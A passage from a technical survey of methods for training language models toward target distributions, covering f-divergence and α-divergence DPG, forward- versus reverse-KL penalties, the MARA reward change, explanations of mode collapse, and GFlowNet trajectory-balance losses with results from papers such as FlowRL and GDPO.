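Differentiating each term gives $f'(\pi(y)/p(y))\, \nabla \pi(y)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is an average over the policy's own samples:

$$\nabla D_f(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right) \nabla \log \pi(y)\right].$$

This has the form of an ordinary policy gradient with a reward of $-f'(\pi(y)/p(y))$. Go and colleagues call this quantity a pseudo-reward because it changes as the policy changes. The training loop is the same as in DPG, including the estimate of $Z$, except for the formula for the sample weight.

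The table gives this weight for four divergences. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the sum of the KL divergences from each distribution to the average of the two (some authors halve it). A constant has been subtracted from each formula so that a response with the right probability has a weight of zero. Subtracting it doesn't change the average update.

| Divergence | Weight | Policy's probability ten times too high | Ten times too low | Response impossible under the target |
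|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $p/\pi - 1$ | −0.90 | +9.00 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | $\ln(p/\pi)$ | −2.30 | +2.30 | −∞ |
| Total variation | −0.5 or +0.5 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\ln(1 + p/\pi) - \ln 2$ | −0.60 | +1.70 | −0.69 |

Forward KL gives neglected responses a very large weight but never penalizes an unwanted response by more than 1. Reverse KL penalizes unwanted responses without limit, so for a filtered target it is infinite if the policy can produce any response that fails the filter. Total variation weights responses only by whether their probability is too high or too low. Jensen–Shannon has a bounded penalty, and its weight for neglected responses grows slowly.

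Of the four divergences, only forward KL pushes strongly toward an answer the policy has almost stopped giving. The weights alone don't show this, because the policy rarely samples such an answer. Suppose the target is 51% coffee and 49% tea, and the policy suggests tea 1% of the time. The average push on the log odds of tea is then 0.48 with forward KL, 0.045 with reverse KL, 0.035 with Jensen–Shannon and 0.01 with total variation. As tea becomes rarer still, the push approaches 0.49 with forward KL and zero with the other three.

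That pull depends entirely on the rare samples that mention tea. With only two possible answers, the noise grows in proportion to the pull, so the divergences effectively differ only in step size. But with thousands of possible responses, a few very large forward-KL weights can outweigh the rest of the batch.

### Four divergences on GPT-2

Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on 13 tasks, mostly with the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. In one task, the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that the text had positive sentiment, and the target was the KL-penalized one with $\beta = 0.1$. This target multiplies the reference model's probability by the tenth power of the classifier's, so a text rated 50% likely to be positive gets about a thousandth of the weight of one rated 99%. Minimizing reverse KL to this target is the same as standard KL-penalized training, so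 the experiment compares the standard method with three alternatives with the same optimum.

Training with reverse KL produced by far the lowest reverse KL but did not reduce the other three divergences. It also produced the most positive text and the lowest entropy, and moved the model far from the original. Training with any of the other three reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

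Forward KL did badly when useful samples were rare. The researchers required the text to contain "amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" or "Wikileaks", which appear in GPT-2's texts at rates from 1 in 1,000 to 8 in a million. Every alternative they could apply beat forward KL, even when they measured success by forward KL. They attribute this to the high variance of its weights. Reverse KL again tended to give lower entropy, but its sentences were not significantly less diverse.

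Two tasks set target averages. In the first, half of GPT-2's biographies had to contain more female than male pronouns, and all of them had to be about science. Reverse KL came closest but lost some entropy, and forward KL was again the worst. The second task concerned regard, a classifier's score for how respectfully a text treats a group. Texts about Muslims averaged 0.385, and the goal was 0.568, the average for texts about Christians. Training moved the ratio between the groups from 1:0.677 to 1:0.801 on average, which closes a little under 40% of the gap. Total variation had trouble on this task because the policy started close to the target. The weight it gives each sample jumps between −0.5 and +0.5 even when the error is small, so the updates stayed noisy.

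On Korbak and colleagues' summarization task, minimizing Jensen–Shannon divergence again brought the model closer to the target distribution than minimizing forward KL. Its summaries also overlapped more with human-written ones, although training didn't use those.

Across the tasks, reverse KL gave high alignment scores and low diversity, while forward KL gave the opposite. Jensen–Shannon fell between the two, and no other divergence beat it on both measures in any comparison. The ordering was the same on the sentiment task for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. These results make Jensen–Shannon a sensible default. However, the alignment score is the average of the feature that training was meant to increase, so a policy can score higher than the target, which is an error in proportional sampling.

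### Interpolating between forward and reverse KL

A developer can also use a family of divergences with a continuous parameter. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, used α-divergences, which approach forward KL as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and reverse KL as it approaches 1. Their method, α-DPG, trains the model toward the filtered target, with correctness as the filter. If the reference model produces one correct proof nine times as often as another, the target preserves that ratio.

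The weight on each sample, after dropping a constant factor, is

$$\min\left(\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; M\right),$$

where $M$ is a cap that the researchers set to 10. The table shows how $\alpha$ changes what the policy learns from.

| $\alpha$ | Correct response, ten times too unlikely | Correct response, ten times too likely | Incorrect response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +9.0 | −0.90 | −1 |
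| 0.25 | +4.6 | −0.82 | −1 |
| 0.5 | +2.2 | −0.68 | −1 |
| 0.999 | +0.002 | −0.002 | −1 |

At 0.999, all correct responses have almost the same weight, so training is nearly identical to REINFORCE with a reward for correctness. The proportions among correct responses barely affect training at this value, but they matter a great deal at 0.

An exact formula for the divergence shows the same tradeoff. Write $c$ for the probability that the policy's response is correct, and $\pi_+$ for the policy's distribution among correct responses. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

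$$D_\alpha(\pi, p) = \frac{1 - c^\alpha}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} + c^\alpha D_\alpha(\pi_+, p).$$

The first term measures incorrect responses and the second measures wrong proportions among correct ones. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit unless every response is correct, while the second stays finite.

The paper illustrates this with three possible responses. The first and third are correct, and the target gives each of them half the probability. One policy splits its probability 33/34/33, so it is wrong about a third of the time but treats the correct responses equally. Another splits it 80/10/10. The first policy has the lower divergence at $\alpha = 0$ (0.42 against 0.57), but the second has a lower divergence at 0.5 (0.58 against 0.75) and a much lower one at 0.9 (1.33 against 3.47).

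The cap on the weights keeps training stable. Without it, α-DPG was unstable for $\alpha$ of about 0.5 or less. At $\alpha = 0$, the cap applies to any response whose probability is more than 11 times below its target, and at $\alpha = 0.5$, to any more than 121 times below. The optimum stays the same because a response whose probability matches its target still has a weight of zero. But the cap weakens forward KL's tendency to raise the probability of responses the model has almost stopped producing, so the $\alpha = 0$ results are for a capped version of forward KL.

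### Theorem proving in Lean

The researchers tested α-DPG with Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used about 10,000 solvable problems, keeping 200 for testing. Training ran for 200 steps, each using 512 generated proofs. They estimated each problem's $Z$, the reference model's success rate, from only four proofs. Using 128 gave no clear advantage.

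The main baseline was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt. The first group of rows below also includes three similar algorithms (ReMax, RLOO and GPG) and three attempts to preserve diversity: a strong KL penalty, a bonus for unlikely correct proofs, and training directly on pass@k.

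| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 |
| GRPO, KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0$ | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
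| α-DPG, 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, 0.97 | 70.3 | 81.5 |
| α-DPG, 0.995 | 72.0 | 82.5 |
| α-DPG, 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

Raising $\alpha$ traded coverage for precision, as the theory predicts. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the model solved 15 more of the 200 test problems in 256 attempts than GRPO without a penalty. The lead over the methods designed to preserve diversity is much smaller, with α-DPG's best coverage two problems ahead of pass@k training and three ahead of GRPO with a strong penalty. Coverage also fell by nine problems between $\alpha = 0.96$ and $0.97$, then recovered by four at $0.98$, so small differences in the last column mean little.

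The researchers also classified problems as easy (solved in at least 80% of attempts), medium (20% to 80%) or hard (below 20%) for each model. GRPO and α-DPG at 0.999 made many medium and hard problems easy, but they stopped solving others. α-DPG at 0.25 and GRPO with the strong penalty improved on fewer problems and stopped solving only three.

Proofs became more uniform under GRPO. The entropy of the lemmas and theorems they relied on fell from 4.14 for the reference model to 2.60 with GRPO, but only to 3.87 with α-DPG at α = 0.25. On one problem, 16 samples from the GRPO model were identical.

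None of these measures tests whether a trained model produces correct proofs in the same proportions as the target. The precision figures do show that the trained models matched the target poorly. The filtered target is always correct on any problem the reference model can solve at all, yet no trained model exceeded 73% on the first attempt. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from one task and one starting model.

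### Measuring distance to a target or penalizing distance from the reference model

In f-DPG and α-DPG, the developer fixes the target first, and the divergence measures how far the policy is from it. In reinforcement learning, a divergence more often appears as a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and changing that penalty changes the target.

The target for reward maximization with a reverse-KL penalty is the familiar $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp(R(y)/\beta)$, up to a constant. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the corresponding target for a forward-KL penalty. Apart from a constant, the objective is

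$$\sum_y \pi(y) R(y) + \beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \log \pi(y).$$

At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each probability equals the same number $\Lambda$, so $R(y) + \beta \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y) = \Lambda$. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. (This assumes that the reference model can produce a response with the highest reward.)

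In the earlier example, people choose the three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the reference model gives them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the target is 95.1%, 4.8% and 0.2% under the reverse-KL penalty, and 94.2%, 5.5% and 0.4% under the forward-KL penalty. Switching from reverse to forward KL therefore barely helps the people who prefer the second or third answer.

The difference is larger when the penalty is weak. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0.9, and $\beta = 0.001$. The second answer's probability is about $10^{-43}$ under the reverse-KL penalty and 0.5% under the forward-KL penalty. Even 0.5% is tiny for an answer whose reward is nearly as high, but 256 samples would include that answer 72% of the time. A forward-KL penalty can therefore improve coverage considerably without giving reasonable proportions.

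GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with a forward-KL penalty generally doesn't minimize forward KL to any fixed target. The derivative of forward KL to a target $h$ is $-h(y)/\pi(y)$, which depends on the policy's probability for every response. The reward contributes $R(y)$ to the derivative of the penalized objective, regardless of the policy. Results about forward KL as a distance to a target therefore don't automatically apply to forward KL as a penalty.

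*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses divergences as penalties to address the loss of coverage in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The method divides the training problems into two sets. On one set, the policy is free to explore. On the other, a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty toward the reference model helps the policy retain existing abilities. Forward KL suits this purpose because it is large when the policy gives low probability to outputs that the reference model produces often. However, it also preserves the reference model's other tendencies, including giving too little probability to minority answers.

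The strength of a penalty is also hard to interpret. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what $\beta$ means when the reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for others. If the reference model is correct with probability $A_1$, then a target that is correct with probability $\mu$ requires

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log \frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log \frac{1 - A_1}{A_1}}.$$

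For a target that is correct 90% of the time, $\beta$ should be 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Using a single $\beta$ for a whole dataset therefore gives a different target accuracy on each problem. Dymetman suggests choosing $\mu$ and calculating $\beta$ from an estimate of the reference model's success rate.

### Whether the target or the divergence causes collapse

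Researchers disagree about why reinforcement learning makes models' outputs less varied. Kruszewski and colleagues blame reverse KL. With binary rewards, the KL-penalized target approaches the reference model restricted to correct responses as $\beta$ shrinks. On a problem that the reference model solves 10% of the time, $\beta = 0.1$ already gives a target that is correct 99.96% of the time. This target keeps correct responses in their original proportions, so Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that variety is lost by using reverse KL to fit a model that can't match the target exactly. *Beyond Mode Collapse* gives a similar explanation. Sinha and colleagues instead blame maximizing expected reward, which a KL penalty merely counteracts.

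GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual settings specify a concentrated target, so a perfectly trained model would collapse too. Their argument rests on the odds between any two responses under the KL-penalized target. If the reference model gives the responses probabilities of $q_1$ and $q_2$, and their rewards are $R_1$ and $R_2$, then their probabilities under the target, $p_1$ and $p_2$, satisfy

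$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{q_1}{q_2}\, \exp\left(\frac{R_1 - R_2}{\beta}\right).$$

A small $\beta$ greatly magnifies any difference in reward, as in the example with rewards of 1 and 0.9. If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds are the same as in the reference model for every $\beta$, so weakening the penalty doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. If the less likely response has the higher reward, the two factors cancel at a single value of $\beta$. In one of the paper's simulations, one answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05, and another had a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that they are equally likely at $\beta = 0.25/1.9 \approx 0.13$, and the trained policy's preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

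The two groups also mean different things by diversity. Kruszewski and colleagues want the model to keep the reference model's proportions among correct responses, even if they are 99 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability, so they would consider that split collapsed.

Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that all good responses are equally likely under the target. Responses with rewards below a threshold $\tau$ keep their original reward. In each batch, the developer picks as an anchor $z$ the response with a reward of at least $\tau$ that is most likely under the reference model. Every response above the threshold then gets

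$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta\left(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right).$$

Substituting this into the KL-penalized target cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so every response above the threshold has the same score. The change in reward can be tiny. If two correct answers have reference probabilities in a ratio of 4 to 1 and $\beta = 0.01$, raising the rarer answer's reward from 1 to 1.014 makes the two equally likely under the target.

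The same trick can produce shares that match preferences instead of equal shares. A reward of $\beta(r(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ gives the softmax of $r$, which is the preference-matching target. If the developer applied this reward to every string, that target's problems with length and meaningless text would return. MARA avoids some of these problems by leaving the rewards of low-scoring responses unchanged, but an answer with more acceptable wordings still gets a larger share.

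GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on three tasks:

- **Choosing 1 or 2.** Qwen2.5-3B had to pick one of the two numbers at random and got a reward of 1 for either. With ordinary KL-penalized training, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two about equally often. It worked with both forward and reverse KL penalties.
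- **Creative chat.** They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and counted distinct ideas among ten responses. The original model averaged 4.01 and RLOO 3.88. MARA averaged 4.14 with a reverse-KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward-KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. Ordinary training had hardly reduced this measure, so there was little collapse to repair.
- **Drug design.** On one of two tasks, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules within a budget of 10,000 evaluations, compared with 6,569 for a standard algorithm. A broader measure, based on how different the molecules' structures were, didn't improve.

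The number task is the clearest test of MARA but doesn't fully support the paper's explanation of collapse. Both answers have the same reward, so the ordinary target keeps the original model's ratio between them. If that model chose 1 in 80% of its valid answers, a perfectly trained policy would do so too. A run that always produces 1 matches the target only if the original model almost never chose 2, and a run that ends up always producing 2 has moved away from the target. Something in training must have contributed to the collapse, such as random drift from finite samples.

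The target also doesn't easily explain the loss of coverage in Lean. With binary rewards, the KL-penalized target is at least as likely as the reference model to be correct on each problem. A policy that matched this target would not solve fewer problems in 256 attempts, at least on its training problems. Yet with GRPO without a penalty, coverage on the test problems fell from 86.5% to 81.0%.

That comparison doesn't isolate reverse KL either, because this version of GRPO had no KL penalty and therefore no unique target. Dymetman explains that without the penalty, every distribution over correct responses has the same expected reward, whether it contains one proof or thousands. The baseline with the usual KL penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) has a target close to the filtered model. Its coverage was 87.0%, about the same as most settings of α-DPG, though its precision was lower. GX-Chen and colleagues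 add that some implementations of GRPO may have estimated forward KL by accident, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Dymetman, who also co-wrote *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, offers a third account that combines a small $\beta$ with a model too limited to match the target. When $\beta$ is small, the objective favors whichever available policy is correct most often, even if its proportions are far from the target's. A model can easily memorize one correct response, but reproducing the right proportions across all correct responses is much harder.

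This can be seen in a small example where each sequence has three tokens, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if its first and last tokens are the same. The policy's probabilities for each token depend only on the token before it, so the third token can't depend directly on the first. Dymetman computed every gradient exactly, without sampling. At $\beta = 0.2$, the policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone.

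The total variation distance from the filtered target settled near 0.67 as $\beta$ fell, although a policy of the same kind could reach 0.37. The best policy by forward KL covered the correct sequences much better, but only 39% of its outputs were correct. For a limited model, therefore, no choice of divergence removes the tradeoff between missing correct sequences and producing incorrect ones.

The policy also collapsed when Dymetman gave it enough memory to match the target exactly. At small $\beta$, the strong early push toward correctness still led training to a concentrated policy. This suggests that the collapse comes from the path training takes under reverse KL, since the target, the model's limits and sampling noise can't explain it.

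Go and colleagues got a less pessimistic result with a target that had the same architecture as the policy. Under reverse KL, entropy dropped sharply early in training, but the policy later recovered and covered the rest of the target. The two results are compatible, since the targets and settings were different, but this one shows that an early loss of variety isn't always permanent.

Both the divergence and the target can reduce diversity. When the GPT-2 sentiment experiment changed the divergence but kept the target fixed, reverse KL produced less varied text than the alternatives. MARA's results on the number task show that changing the target matters too, even with the same divergence. With unequal rewards and a very small $\beta$, the target alone is enough to eliminate nearly all but the best-scoring answer. With binary rewards, any concentration beyond the reference model's own must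 come from training.

A more decisive experiment would combine the two comparisons on prompts with a few correct answers. Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers in a ratio of 80 to 20. A developer could train toward that ratio and toward 50/50, using forward and reverse KL for each, and count how often the trained model gives each answer. If the model matched both targets under both divergences, GX-Chen and colleagues would be right about the main cause. If reverse KL ended near 100/0 for both targets while forward KL matched them, the evidence would favor Kruszewski and colleagues.

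Kruszewski and colleagues propose another test to separate the effect of the training path from the limits of the model. A developer would start training with a low $\alpha$ and raise it gradually. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained at the high value throughout, the path would matter. If both had the same coverage, that coverage would more likely reflect the best solution available to the model under that divergence.

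## Training with GFlowNet losses

Most training methods learn from the policy's own responses, so answers that the policy rarely gives are hard to restore. DPG can learn from responses drawn from other sources, but it must then weight each one by a probability ratio, which may be enormous. The losses developed for generative flow networks (GFlowNets) can use responses from any source without such ratios. GFlowNets come from work on scientific discovery, where many good candidate molecules are more useful than one.

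### Flows and trajectory balance

Generating a response can be compared to water running through branching pipes. The water enters at the empty response, each branch adds a token, and each outlet is a complete response. The aim is for the flow from each outlet to equal that response's reward, $R(y)$, which can't be negative. If it does and no water leaks, the flow through a partly written response equals the total reward of all complete responses that begin with it.

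Suppose the possible responses are "iced coffee", "iced tea" and "hot tea", with rewards of 30, 10 and 60. The flow is 40 through "iced" and 60 through "hot", and the total is 100. A policy that follows the flow writes "iced" 40% of the time and then continues with "coffee" in 30/40, or 75%, of those cases. So 30% of its responses are "iced coffee", as intended. With $F$ for the flow through a prefix and $Z$ for the total, the intermediate flows cancel in the same way for any response of $n$ tokens:

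$$\pi(y) = \frac{F(y_1)}{Z} \cdot \frac{F(y_{1:2})}{F(y_1)} \cdots \frac{R(y)}{F(y_{1:n-1})} = \frac{R(y)}{Z}.$$

To calculate the flows directly, a developer would have to add up the rewards of every possible continuation. Trajectory balance avoids this by looking only at the two ends of a path and treating $Z$ as a number to learn. In its general form, it requires that for every path from an empty start $s_0$ to a finished object $s_n$,

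$$Z \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) = R(s_n) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t).$$

Here $P_F$ is the policy's probability of each building step. $P_B$, the backward policy, divides the flow into an object among the partly built objects that could have come just before it. This term is necessary for molecules because the same molecule can be built in several orders. If there are two orders, each should carry half of the molecule's reward, because if each carried all of it, the molecule would be sampled twice as often as it should be.

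Text written from left to right has no such ambiguity. The only way to reach "iced tea" is from "iced", so each prefix has one parent and every $P_B$ equals 1. The product of the forward probabilities is just the probability of the response, and the condition becomes $Z\pi(y) = R(y)$. The trajectory balance loss is the squared gap between the logarithms of the two sides:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TB}}(y) = \left(\log Z + \log \pi(y) - \log R(y)\right)^2.$$

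Because each prefix has only one parent, the GFlowNet loss reduces to a regression that fits each response's log probability to its log reward, $\log R(y)$, minus a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. Having one parent per prefix doesn't solve the problem of duplicate wordings, since "iced tea" and "tea with ice" are still separate responses. Any energy-based score can serve as $R$. Setting $R(y) = \exp r(y)$ gives the preference-matching target, and multiplying this by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ gives the KL-penalized one.

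A related condition, detailed balance, removes $Z$ altogether if the developer can assign a reward to stopping at any point. The flow that ends at a prefix $s$ is then $R(s)$, which must equal $F(s)\,\pi(\text{stop} \mid s)$. So $F(s) = R(s)/\pi(\text{stop} \mid s)$, and for each prefix $s'$ that adds one token to $s$, the flow into $s'$ is right if

$$\frac{R(s)\,\pi(s' \mid s)}{\pi(\text{stop} \mid s)} = \frac{R(s')}{\pi(\text{stop} \mid s')}.$$

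Every term comes from the policy or the reward. Subtrajectory balance applies the same idea to stretches of several tokens.

### On-policy, the loss is reverse KL

Call the gap inside the trajectory balance loss $\delta(y)$. The gradient for one response is $2\,\delta(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$. Averaging over the policy's own responses gives

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(\log \pi(y) - \log R(y)\right) \nabla \log \pi(y)\right] + 2 \log Z\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y)\right].$$

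The second average is zero, as it was for the DPG baseline. The first is the gradient of reverse KL to the target $p = R/Z$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{TB}}(y)\right] = 2\,\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p).$$

*FlowRL* proves this equivalence. With $R = \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$, trajectory balance on the policy's own samples therefore has the same average update as ordinary KL-penalized training, apart from a constant factor. It is also just as weak at bringing back answers the policy has almost stopped giving. The contrast that GFlowNet papers often draw between matching a distribution and maximizing reward holds only when the reinforcement learning they compare against has no KL penalty, or a much weaker one.

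The loss also lets the developer choose where the training responses come from. The gap is zero for every response when the policy matches the target, so the optimum is the same for any sampling distribution that covers all responses. Suppose the target is 51% coffee and 49% tea and the policy suggests tea 1% of the time. Trajectory balance pushes each tea response up with a weight of $\ln(0.49/0.01) = 3.89$ and each coffee response down with a weight of 0.66. On the policy's own samples, the average push on the log odds of tea is 0.045, the same as for reverse KL. On batches that are half tea, the average push is 1.93, about 43 times as strong.

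These weights are logarithms, whereas DPG's are ratios. The two equally good responses whose DPG weights differed by a factor of about 500 million have trajectory balance weights that differ by only 20.

The freedom to choose training samples has two limits. If the policy can't match the target exactly, the choice of samples determines where the remaining errors fall. Also, the effect of an error in $Z$ averages out on the policy's own samples, but not on samples from elsewhere. If the estimate of $Z$ is too high, training pushes down the probability of every response in the batch, including the rare ones the developer supplied.

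### Matching a known distribution

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* provides the clearest test of a GFlowNet loss on a language model because it uses a known target distribution. It prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The original model strongly favored some numbers. Training with PPO taught it to produce valid numbers but left the distribution skewed, because rewarding all valid numbers equally does not push the model to change their proportions.

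GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence from the uniform target from 3.37 to 0.0000975. By Pinsker's inequality, less than one percentage point of the probability was misplaced after training. The researchers drew 512,000 numbers to display the results, so sampling error was small. The task is very easy by the standards of this field because the answers are a few characters long and the wording never varies. Supervised training on random numbers would also have worked.

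Their other experiments involved targets that are easy to score but hard to sample. If a five-sentence story is missing its fourth sentence, a language model can score any candidate by computing the probability of the whole story. But it generates text from left to right, so it normally produces the fourth sentence without using the fifth. The researchers trained a copy of the model to sample from the posterior, which is the distribution of the missing sentence given the other four, using the probability of the whole story as the reward.

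After training on 900 stories, the GFlowNet model wrote sentences for 100 test stories that were closer in meaning to the originals than those from supervised training (0.184 against 0.094 on BERTScore, a similarity measure). GPT-4 also rated them higher, at 3.4 against 2.7. When continuing sentences, the GFlowNet model found more likely sentences than the usual search methods. Its sentences were also more varied than those from diverse beam search, even when that method had five times as much computation.

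"Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models" also treats a chain of reasoning as the missing part between a question and its answer. The task was for GPT-J to solve arithmetic problems using a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. Training used 1,000 examples with answers and 50 with worked solutions.

| Method | 3 numbers (%) | 4 numbers (%) | 5 numbers, not in training (%) |
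|---|---|---|---|
| 20 examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| Supervised training | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| GFlowNet training | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

Each batch in this experiment mixed responses from the policy, responses from the policy at an altered temperature, and stored responses from earlier in training. The researchers put the 50 worked solutions in this store at the start, so the model could learn from good solutions before it could write them. PPO found sequences that earned high rewards but were not valid calls to the calculator. The researchers attribute GFlowNet training's success to matching the whole distribution, but the store of solutions may have contributed as much as the loss.

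GFlowNet training gave higher accuracy than supervised training in classifying film reviews as objective or subjective with 10 labeled examples (71.4% against 64.3%) and with 20 (81.1% against 69.1%). With 50 examples, supervised training was slightly more accurate, at 89.7% against 87.7%. None of these tasks measured whether sentences or reasoning chains appeared in the right proportions.

### Learning from stored preferences

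These losses seem well suited to datasets of human comparisons, where none of the responses come from the model being trained. In *GDPO*, Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (2024) trained OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters directly on such data, using detailed balance and no separate reward model. The reward for a prefix combines the reference model's probability for the latest token with a bonus where the reference model is likely to stop. At the end of a response, the reward also depends on whether people preferred that response to the alternative.

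That last term is the logarithm of 1 for a preferred response and the logarithm of 0 for a rejected one, which implementations have to replace with a large negative number. The term is therefore the same whether a small majority or nearly everyone preferred the response. GDPO samples in proportion to a reward that doesn't include what proportion of people preferred each response.

On a dialogue dataset with 170,000 examples, GPT-4 compared the model's responses with reference answers. Diversity was measured as the average distance between the responses' semantic embeddings.

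| Method | Temperature | Win rate (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.0 | 51.8 ± 1.9 | 35.3 |
| DPO | 1.2 | 46.7 ± 1.8 | 42.8 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 20.6 ± 13.2 | 50.8 |
| GDPO | 1.0 | 43.7 ± 9.0 | 69.0 |

GDPO's increase in diversity is large, and raising DPO's sampling temperature couldn't reproduce it. The effect on quality is harder to judge. GDPO's win rate has a standard error of nine points, so it could be about as good as DPO or much worse. Kwon and colleagues found that GDPO did poorly on summarization, where good answers vary less. The diversity measure also doesn't distinguish varied good answers from off-topic responses.

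### FlowRL on mathematics and code

*FlowRL* applied trajectory balance to reinforcement learning for reasoning, where a response may run to thousands of tokens. It uses the KL-penalized target, with the reward multiplied by a constant $b$. (This is $1/\beta$ in the notation of earlier sections, though the paper calls it $\beta$.) The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = w \left(\log Z_\phi(x) + \frac{1}{|y|} \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - b\,\hat{r}(x,y)\right)^2,$$

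with $b = 15$. The researchers made four changes to plain trajectory balance:

- A small three-layer network, $Z_\phi$, reads the language model's internal representation of the prompt and predicts $\log Z$.
- The loss divides log probabilities by the response's length, $|y|$, because gradients otherwise exploded on long responses.
- The standardized reward, $\hat{r}$, is the reward minus the average for the eight responses to the same prompt, divided by their standard deviation.
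- The weight $w$ corrects for the fact that a slightly older version of the policy generated the responses. It is the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, kept within a narrow range.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 35.6% on six mathematics benchmarks after FlowRL training, compared with 32.5% after GRPO and 32.0% after PPO. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% with FlowRL, 38.3% with GRPO and 43.3% with PPO. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems did better with FlowRL on all three benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 37.4% of problems per attempt and 56.3% within 16 attempts, compared with 35.1% and 54.5% with PPO.

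Removing FlowRL's correction for older samples lowered the 7B model's average mathematics score from 35.6% to 26.7%. This drop is awkward for trajectory balance, whose main advantage is supposed to be that it can learn from any samples. An inaccurate $Z_\phi$ might be responsible, since its errors stop averaging out when the samples are old. FlowRL used trajectory balance almost entirely on the policy's own recent responses, where the loss's average update is close to that of reverse KL.

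To measure diversity, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini 16 solutions to each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and asked for a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that at least 14 solutions took essentially the same approach, and a score of 5 means that no approach appeared more than three times. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the best of the other methods. The researchers told the judge to rate the approaches attempted and did not mention correctness, so 16 different wrong solutions would score 5. The scale also doesn't measure whether approaches appear in the proportions the rewards imply, since an even spread always gets the highest score.

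### The dispute over the learned partition function

The policy in FlowRL starts as a capable language model, while $Z_\phi$ starts with random parameters and has only a few hundred steps to learn. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GFlowRL* that $Z_\phi$ contributes only noise. When they replaced its output with random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, average accuracy on the 7B mathematics task went from 35.61% to 36.19%.

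In the public logs of a FlowRL run, 55 of the 421 steps had a gradient norm above a million, while GRPO's norms averaged 0.24. Developers usually rescale gradients that exceed a limit, which was 1 here, so such a gradient would not cause a proportionally large change to the policy. The step would still waste the batch if the gradient's direction was mostly noise.

Their replacement is an average over the $G$ responses that training already generates for each prompt:

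$$\log \hat{Z}(x) = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \left(b\,r(x,y_i) + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i|x)\right),$$

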